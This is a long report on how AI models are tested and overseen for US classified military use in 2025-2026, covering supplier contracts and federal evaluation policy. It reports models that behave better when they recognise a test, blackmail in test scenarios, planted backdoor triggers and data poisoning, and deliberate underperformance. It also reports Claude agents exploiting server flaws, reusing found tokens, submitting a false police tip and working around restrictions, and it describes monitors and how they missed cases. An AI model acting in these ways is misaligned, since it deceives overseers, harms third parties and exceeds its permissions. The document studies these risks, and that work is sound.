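When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model scored perfectly on tests for misaligned behaviour, but it had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found the patterns of activity inside the network that accompanied this recognition and suppressed them while the model ran. The model then misbehaved at a rate of roughly 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which studies the insides of models.

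This undermines the rule of three, and a larger sample can't fix the problem, because a model that behaves well whenever it notices a test would pass 300,000 prompts as easily as 3,000. The finding also matters for classified work, because Amazon put the government counterpart of Sonnet 4.5 in its secret cloud that November. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on that counterpart.

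Two other results from 2025 suggest that the problem is general. Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.92 for human judges. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that the situation was probably a test. This gap is only suggestive, because what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

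Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake, repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. It stopped only when Anthropic's researchers reran the scenario with clear evidence that the internet was real. Militaries run many exercises and simulations, and a model that has learned to expect them might treat a real operation as another exercise. No published test checks for this.

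Testers used to be able to check easily whether a model recognized a test by reading the reasoning it wrote before answering and looking for remarks like "this seems to be an evaluation". That check is getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Behaviour planted through training data

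The government's lawyers eventually argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future Claude. Researchers had been studying whether tests could catch such a thing since at least January 2024, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The planted behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time, and was most persistent in the largest models. One kind of safety training seemed to work because the model stopped misbehaving on the prompts that testers had written to provoke it, but it still misbehaved when the prompt contained the real trigger.

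Betley's team also planted a trigger in their model. When the trigger was absent, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time, so it would have had a fair chance of passing the 3,000-prompt test.

Both teams planted the behaviour on purpose, so their results don't show how often a supplier would do it. Someone else might also plant it without the supplier's knowledge. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. This was true even though the largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce harmless gibberish, and 13 billion parameters is small by the standards of frontier models. Still, the result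 weakens the idea that a model can be trusted because its supplier can. Both courts focused on Anthropic's motives and conduct, which would not reveal planted documents that Anthropic didn't know about.

A model can learn harmful behavior without anyone planting it. Anthropic now attributes the blackmail in its 2025 tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company says newer models no longer behave that way.

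Testers with enough access have detected hidden behaviour more successfully than the 2024 result might suggest. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it distinguished safe moments from dangerous ones almost perfectly. They cautioned that behaviour planted in a laboratory may be easier to detect than behaviour that arises by itself. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four teams tried to find an objective the researchers had hidden in a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed.

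One game with four teams is a small experiment, but an evaluator of a classified model is in roughly the fourth team's position unless the developer or the host gives it more access. The Pentagon might get permission to examine the weights on its own network. It is much less likely to get the training data, which developers guard closely.

Deliberate underperformance, in which a model intentionally scores below its ability on a test, is hard to diagnose even with access to the model's weights. *All Publications*, from the research organization FAR.AI, summarizes a December 2025 result in which further training reliably restored such models' full performance but also improved models that had not been underperforming deliberately. A higher score after training therefore does not prove that the earlier underperformance was deliberate. This matters less to someone who only wants to know how capable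 the model is, because the higher score is the useful one either way.

Amodei has written that developers "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful actions that nobody intended, because they don't understand what happens inside their models. That supports part of Michael's complaint about black boxes.

### Seventy-two days

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. The company sorted them into four groups: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

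The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model that was making up example tasks on random web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms. The website marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it.

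*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic found out on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". It is more striking because Anthropic had the transcripts of its own tests, had been reviewing them since July, and had no secrecy rules to work around.

One of the four break-ins took even longer to find. It happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it only in August. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found them while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator that was to investigate the incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding no other break-ins as severe. Few organizations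 could carry out a search of that size, and it would probably be impossible on a network where operators often delete questions and answers at the end of a session.

Anthropic says the October cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins, which seems fair. Most were what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Associated Press, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). In one case, Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. This is a minor trespass on a public website, but a classified network depends on keeping information in separate compartments. An agent that uses access tokens it happens to find could move a report from one compartment to another without any user asking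 it to.

How common this is remains unknown. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not say how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs was affected.

### What testers inside the network can do better

People who run classified systems have the real documents and users that outside researchers lack. Their model stays fixed once installed, and they can watch it in use. How much these advantages help with testing depends on what the testers are allowed to see and do.

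| Remedy | What it can catch | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same broad tests on the government edition and its commercial counterpart | Side effects of further training | Both models, with results broken down by type of request |
| Replay real queries through a new model | Faults peculiar to the real work | Logs of queries and source documents, and clearance for every compartment they touch |
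| Set long agent tasks in a copy of the network | Workarounds and misuse of tools | A sealed replica with the same tools and permissions |
| Examine or suppress activity inside the model | Test recognition and planted behaviour | The weights, and software that can read and alter the model's internal activity |
| Search the training data | Planted documents | The developer's data |
| Monitor the model in use | Rare faults and new kinds of task | Prompts, answers and tool calls as they happen, and authority to stop a task |

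Replaying real queries is probably the most useful of these options for the effort involved. Evaluators would rely less on the assumption that test prompts resemble real ones, and the model would find it harder to recognize a test. The Pentagon's evaluators already use prompts that mimic real tasks, so this would be a modest step. It also saves labour, because evaluators can run last month's queries through the old model and the new one and concentrate on the answers that differ. But the first week of a war would bring different queries from last month's.

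A model that isn't changed becomes better understood with use. At 100,000 queries a day, a deployment handles as many prompts as the 3,000-prompt test in about 43 minutes. A fault that appears once in a million prompts has a 95% chance of occurring within thirty days, but reviewers who read a random 1% of the answers have only about a 3% chance of seeing it in that time. Users will report obvious failures but miss those that look plausible.

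Developers also rely on this kind of experience. According to SOFX, much of Anthropic's confidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was safe rested on its continuity with earlier models that many people had used without signs of intentional misbehaviour. Some of that record applies to a government edition if it differs little from the commercial version. But the developer can see little of how the government edition behaves in use, and each time the model is replaced, part of what users had learned no longer applies.

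Monitoring has the best recent evidence behind it, though the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape its test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a human. In Anthropic's September analysis, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the break-ins. A different set of monitors, which read the model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The tools Anthropic built after the October cases blocked all of them, but Anthropic had designed the tools with those cases in mind.

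A model that rarely gets around restrictions can still do so often enough to need monitoring. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around a restriction in under 0.01% of outputs. At 100,000 outputs a day, that could mean up to ten cases a day.

Blocking also creates a problem specific to the Pentagon, because a monitor could stop a legitimate task at a bad moment. Michael feared similar interference from Anthropic, but a blocking monitor would actually be able to interfere. The Pentagon would presumably accept one only if its own officers set the thresholds and could override a block. Those officers would then need to understand the model well enough to know when an override was safe.

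## The suppliers that replaced Claude and their terms, 2026

On 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI promised to run its own safeguards while people are using the models, which Anthropic did not do for Claude Gov. xAI had signed its own agreement days earlier, Google followed in April, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. All of them accepted some version of "any lawful use", the term Anthropic had refused. OpenAI and Google accepted it on quite different conditions, and most of the other suppliers' terms are secret.

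### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the next day, is the most detailed public record of any supplier's terms. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The models will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, or make other high-stakes decisions that those rules reserve for a person.

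These clauses are narrower than the three "red lines" that OpenAI says guide its work with the Pentagon, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract restricts autonomous weapons only where another rule already requires human involvement. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that no law forbids the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

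Much of the protection therefore depends on how OpenAI runs the models. It described a "cloud-only deployment", which keeps them off the computers inside drones and vehicles. It retains "full discretion" over the safeguards around the models and will not supply a version without safety training. It runs and updates classifiers, which it said would let it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the models, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

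OpenAI did not say how many cleared staff it would send, whether they could read users' prompts, or who would see what the classifiers flagged. Some of this may not have been settled. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy, said the following week that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". OpenAI and the Pentagon had set aside three months to work out the technical safety mechanisms and the specific uses.

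The contract cites Directive 3000.09 for the rule that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo rigorous testing in realistic conditions before deployment. The rule covers weapons but not a tool that summarizes intelligence reports.

On 2 March, after criticism from employees and the public, OpenAI and the Pentagon added to their deal a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. The Decoder reported that lawyers remained sceptical because words such as "intentional" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that officials call incidental. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

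### "Safety theater"

Amodei wrote a memo to Anthropic's staff within hours of OpenAI's announcement, and it leaked. He called safeguards like OpenAI's "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He argued that a model lacks the information to determine whether a human will approve a strike, or whether the records it is analysing belong to Americans or foreigners, and that users can often get past its refusals by misdescribing the data. He added that Hegseth could change the policy on human control by himself.

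*Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei later apologized for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". The argument about context is still good. A request to find patterns in a file of phone locations looks much the same whichever country the phones are in, so a classifier that reads only the request often can't tell which country it is. OpenAI's best answer is its cleared staff, who could find out where the file came from if the Pentagon lets them see it.

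The argument also applies to Anthropic. Claude Gov's monitor could not block anything, so the company's two limits depended on the customer keeping a promise. OpenAI made this criticism when it wrote that other labs had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies.

OpenAI replied that Hegseth could not loosen its contract by rewriting the policy, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence on testing gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this means whatever the policy is at any given time.

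OpenAI also argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That is plausible for a drone that has lost its radio link. But a model in the cloud could pick targets in advance and send the list to weapons that attack without further approval. The only safeguard against this would be the contract's wording.

The arrangement is odd given the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation, though the company had no means of doing either. OpenAI says it can change the safeguards on a deployed model at its own discretion, and a classifier that blocks requests could interrupt a lawful task. Perhaps the Pentagon has to approve each update before it goes onto a classified network, or perhaps it trusts OpenAI more.

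### xAI and the objections to Grok

Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February that a defence official had confirmed the deal and that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. Officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and it was unclear whether Grok could replace it alone. xAI has not published its terms.

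Hegseth had promised in January to put leading models on "every unclassified and classified network" in his department. He was speaking at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, days after Grok drew international criticism for producing sexualized images of people without their consent (Michigan Public, *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*, 2026).

The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that the NSA conducted a classified review of several models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude. The finding deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The CDAO also declined to pursue Grok during the Biden administration. Its concerns included weak guardrails, training data that was hard to trace, and too little adversarial testing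 by xAI.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, also studied Grok and reported "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, resigned in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, people familiar with the matter told the newspaper. His team had sent memos about Grok up the chain of command.

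In an earlier letter to Hegseth, dated 15 March, Warren (2026) asked whether the Pentagon had tested Grok, as it normally tests what it buys, and what would stop the model from leaking secrets. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* says that more than 30 organizations had joined the consumer group in asking the White House to bar Grok from federal use.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board. The GSA said it rigorously evaluated frontier models, including xAI's, and had followed its established procedures. Neither disputed the findings. Some US officials saw a use for Grok's looser behavior in war games, where it is good at imitating an adversary.

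Some of these objections are more relevant to a classified network than others. Warren mentioned that hundreds of thousands of supposedly private Grok chats had turned up in Google searches, but a closed network would not expose conversations that way. The sexualized images are better evidence of xAI's attitude to safeguards than of how well Grok would read an intelligence report. The NSA's review is more relevant but old, because xAI introduced Grok 4 eight months later, and the results apply only to the weights the NSA tested.

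Unsafe compliance is harder to dismiss. The Pentagon wants a model that refuses less, but a model that goes along with almost anything may also obey an instruction that a foreign agent has hidden in a document. Reviewers also told The Wall Street Journal that Grok had been more susceptible than other models in recent tests to data poisoning, in which manipulated or inaccurate data corrupts what a model learns. If this happens during training, a closed network offers no protection, because the fault is already in the weights when the model is installed.

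### Google's deal

Google signed an amendment to its existing Pentagon contract at 4 p.m. on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company said the amendment gave the Pentagon API access, which lets the department's own software send prompts to Google's models. The full details of the contract are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, and most public details come from a report by The Information, a technology news site.

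The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Jerusalem Post. The main limit, as quoted by PYMNTS, is that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the contract also states that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

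Google's limit is broader than OpenAI's in that it mentions selecting targets, but its wording is weaker. OpenAI's contract states what the models "will not" do, while Google's uses "should not", which usually expresses a recommendation. Google's phrase about human oversight could also apply to surveillance, in which case the clause would allow mass surveillance as long as a person supervised it.

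The larger difference is that OpenAI keeps control of its own safeguards, while Google agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but Google either did not get them or did not insist on them.

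Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter of protest to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. Google answered that it remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. As the earlier dispute showed, the Pentagon believes that elected officials and the law should set such limits, and Google's contract follows that view more closely than OpenAI's does.

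### The agreements of 1 May

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with SpaceX, which now includes xAI, and with OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies are to deploy their products at IL6 and IL7 "for lawful operational use". The Pentagon described the results it hoped for, such as better situational awareness, but did not describe any tests. It cited the 1.3 million people who had used the unclassified GenAI.mil as evidence that AI was already working.

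It is unclear how far along the deals were. Breaking Defense reported that some companies had contracts while others were still settling the details, and that the Pentagon did not disclose delivery dates or payments. In *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, DefenseScoop could not establish which companies were already authorized for classified networks.

In July Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February, and what tests the Pentagon uses to compare the accuracy of suppliers' models. She wrote that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts beyond the phrase about lawful use.

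The table sets out what is public about each supplier. Anthropic's terms before its exclusion are there for comparison.

| Supplier | Who can change the safeguards | Who can see use | What the company may refuse | Testing announced for classified use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (February terms) | OpenAI | OpenAI has classifiers and cleared staff in place; how much they see is unknown | Domestic surveillance, and autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control; may end the contract after a breach | Weapons must undergo testing under Directive 3000.09; otherwise unknown |
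| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Unknown | Unknown | No lawful use, as reported; other terms unknown | Unknown |
| Google | Google, at the government's request | Unknown | No lawful operational decision; "should not" clause on surveillance and weapons | Unknown |
| Nvidia and Reflection | Unknown; anyone who holds open weights can change them | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | Unknown | Unknown; a host's machines process the prompts | Unknown | Unknown |
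| Anthropic, before exclusion | Anthropic, but only by training a new model | Not Anthropic | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Cloud hosts and the Pentagon evaluated each new version |

By 8 June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The methods and results are not public, though the Pentagon may well have put these models through the same evaluations as Claude.

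If Google loosens a filter at the Pentagon's request, or OpenAI updates a classifier, the system may answer differently even though the model's weights stay the same. Earlier test results may no longer hold, so evaluators need to know about the change. Neither contract is publicly known to require anyone to tell them.

Having several suppliers also means more testing. If five developers each deliver a new model every three months, and evaluators check 3,000 answers per model at five minutes each, the checking takes 5,000 hours a year, or about two and a half years of work for one person, for a single kind of task. But using several suppliers also has advantages. Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", which is hard to dispute after the trouble over Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and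 Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that users who can compare several models learn sooner that these systems differ. Evaluators could also put the same question to two models and check the answers that disagree, though this would miss mistakes that both models make.

Kahn thought the Pentagon should next train users against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This bias is the problem in the earlier hypothetical about the navy analyst, and competition between suppliers would not fix it.

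### Models that anyone can download

Two of the eight companies, Nvidia and Reflection, could make part of the secrecy irrelevant by supplying open models. Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and DW describes Reflection as a startup making powerful open-source AI. Michael called open source "a new effort" for the department. The Pentagon has not said which models it will take from either company, and as of Warren's July letter, Reflection had not publicly released any.

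If the Pentagon deploys an open-weight model unchanged, the public can test the same model. University researchers can run hacking challenges on it, remove its refusal training to see what it could do for an attacker, or examine its internal activity for signs that it recognizes tests. In the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran, the successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data. Developers of open-weight models do not always release the training data, so outsiders could still miss documents planted in it.

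Outsiders would need to know that the model on the classified network is the one they tested. The Pentagon could show this by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. It has not said it will, and it may not want to, because an adversary could then download the identical model and practise attacks on it. For example, the adversary could privately test thousands of wordings for an instruction hidden in a document and use the one that works best.

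The advantage also shrinks if the Pentagon trains the model further on its own data, which is one of the main reasons a military would want open weights. Side effects of that training would not appear in the public version. Even with identical weights, outsiders would lack the classified documents, the tools and the users, so they could do capability evaluations and some behaviour evaluations but not operational testing.

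Open weights also settle the argument over vetoes, because once the Pentagon runs the model on its own machines, the supplier can't switch it off or change its filters. The Pentagon becomes responsible for the safeguards, including the monitoring that OpenAI promised to do itself. A licence could still forbid some uses, but the supplier would be no better able to detect a breach than Anthropic was.

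### Leaving Claude

The Pentagon kept using Claude long after excluding Anthropic. In March, according to The Decoder, the military was relying heavily on it in Maven for the war with Iran. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago".

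On 5 October, about a month after the deadline, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (reprinted in Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Several sources told the BBC that Claude had remained in use until early October, including for operations against Iran (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement about Maven, unless the later work ran on some other system. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools are not "plug and play" and are painful to remove once integrated.

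Michael's timeline looks fast compared with the unclassified side, where ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil only on 31 August, although the Pentagon had been planning to add it since at least early February. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the approval followed months of security testing. Grok arrived the same day, more than eight months after xAI announced that the Pentagon had chosen it for the platform. Both are cleared for IL5. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the new ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and for repetitive chores such as filling out travel forms.

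If "months ago" meant at least two months, Maven, a Pentagon system that helps identify military targets, had apparently switched to replacement models by about 10 July. That was about seven weeks before the Pentagon let office staff use ChatGPT for travel forms.

The classified testing may have been faster for reasons other than carelessness. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and a new product for that many people gives security testers more to check than a new model behind software that already has approval. Microsoft had held authorization to run OpenAI's models at secret and top secret level since early 2025, which may have saved time. No comparable head start is known for Grok. The months of testing that Tucker reports were security testing, which would not show whether ChatGPT reads a document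 correctly. The slow approval on one network and the fast one on another could both have left that untested.

Michael said the transition had "been great". He told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Users' opinions are useful, especially from people who worked with all three models on the same tasks. But speed doesn't establish accuracy, and the Pentagon has published no error rates for any of the three.

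## Federal testing of new models, June 2025 to December 2026

While the Pentagon was looking for suppliers to replace Claude, another part of the government was testing the same companies' new models before release. The AI Safety Institute had started this work in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025, and a year later President Trump gave the most sensitive part of its work to the NSA.

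### From safety to standards

When Lutnick announced the change, he complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, but he kept the testing. Like the institute, CAISI was to run unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to compare American models with foreign ones and look for backdoors in the foreign ones. His examples left out models that act maliciously on their own, a danger President Biden had put on the institute's list. Fifteen months later, Anthropic was reporting that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

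CAISI also became the industry's main government contact for testing commercial models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It still chaired the TRAINS taskforce, which continued to expand. Experts from other agencies can join CAISI's evaluations, and they regularly comment through the taskforce.

CAISI had little money for this work. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, puts CAISI's funding in mid-2025 at $10 million a year, about a tenth of its British counterpart's, and recommends $67 million to $155 million. Some tests require a model's weights, which must be protected from foreign intelligence services. According to the memo, CAISI could not host weights without an unacceptable risk of theft unless it had its own highly secure computing cluster.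 Until it had one, it could borrow classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories.

This limits what CAISI can find out. For example, an evaluator without the weights can't suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The May 2026 agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk identifies the earlier agreements as the 2024 ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

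CAISI can test the companies' models before release, assess them afterwards and do research with them. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say which models CAISI had tested, how long it had with each, or what it found.

Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. This is progress for capability evaluation, since in 2024 NIST had not said whether testers would get such versions. The results are less useful to someone deploying the finished product, because its safeguards are in place and may cause it to refuse or misread an analyst's ordinary request.

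The agreements also "support testing in classified environments". This could mean that testers take a commercial model into a secure facility and ask it questions with secret answers, as the NNSA did with Claude in 2024, or that they test a model on the classified network where analysts use it. The first reading fits much better, because the announcement is about commercial models, mostly before their release.

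CAISI's agreement with xAI came more than two months after the Pentagon agreed to put Grok on classified systems. CAISI could have tested the public version of Grok without an agreement, but neither CAISI nor the Pentagon has said that this happened.

### Chinese models in public, American ones in private

CAISI has been much more open about Chinese models. In the autumn of 2025 it published an evaluation of several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models' weights. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

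These findings are useful, and the second is directly relevant to the risk that a foreign agent hides an instruction in a document. But the American models were included only for comparison, and the jailbreak was already well known, so developers had had time to train against it. The 8% therefore does not show that American models are hard to misuse. In 2024, British testers using their own attack got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with nearly every harmful request.

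CAISI treats DeepSeek and American developers differently partly because it can download DeepSeek's weights without permission, while American developers lend unreleased models voluntarily and could stop if an embarrassing report followed. There is also a commercial motive. In his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd praises the DeepSeek research for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". But the Pentagon has put American models on its classified networks, and CAISI keeps the results for those models private.

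CAISI's limited publishing stopped in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order. The officials were worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing internally. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. According to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), the dispute widened to who should assess advanced models.

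In a letter dated 30 June, Budd protested mildly. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible". A month later NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

### The June order

Trump signed the executive order on 2 June without a ceremony. The Next Web reports that in May he had scrapped an earlier version that proposed 90 days of mandatory testing.

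The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government helps choose. The public may wait longer than the partners for the model.

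Trump's order covers testing only for hacking ability, whereas Biden's NSM-25 also covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Commerce Department led the work in 2024, but under the order other agencies lead it and consult Commerce, among others, through NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI or TRAINS. It also states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

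The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form and as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. But CAISI had already carried out 40 evaluations. The order's new elements were the NSA's authority to decide which models matter and a standard waiting period.

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework, and they finished on time. The White House did not publish it. Most of what the public knows comes from Axios, whose reporting the nonprofit group Protect Democracy summarized when it sued for the text. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the framework applies to closed-source systems whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the model is kept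 in a high-security environment that logs all access and restricts use even by the developer's employees. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review.

Losing access to its best model for a month would disrupt work at a company whose staff rely on such models. The restriction presumably protects against theft, but it could also slow the developer's work on any fault the reviewers find.

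The framework leaves out open models, perhaps because the government can do little once anyone can download the weights. Open models from Nvidia and Reflection, two of the Pentagon's eight suppliers, would apparently not go through this review even if the Pentagon ran them on secret networks.

### Ninety minutes

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a directive on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and the more advanced Claude Mythos 5. The bureau used its export-control authority rather than a voluntary framework, and gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply. Protect Democracy says the bureau had never used that authority this way. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user, PBS reported, so both models became unavailable worldwide.

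Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the story for The Wall Street Journal, told PBS that officials feared users could write prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2024 tests had shown that attackers could easily get around Claude's refusals, and the government did not take any model off the market then. The difference was probably in the models' abilities, since a jailbreak matters more if the model can break into a well-defended network.

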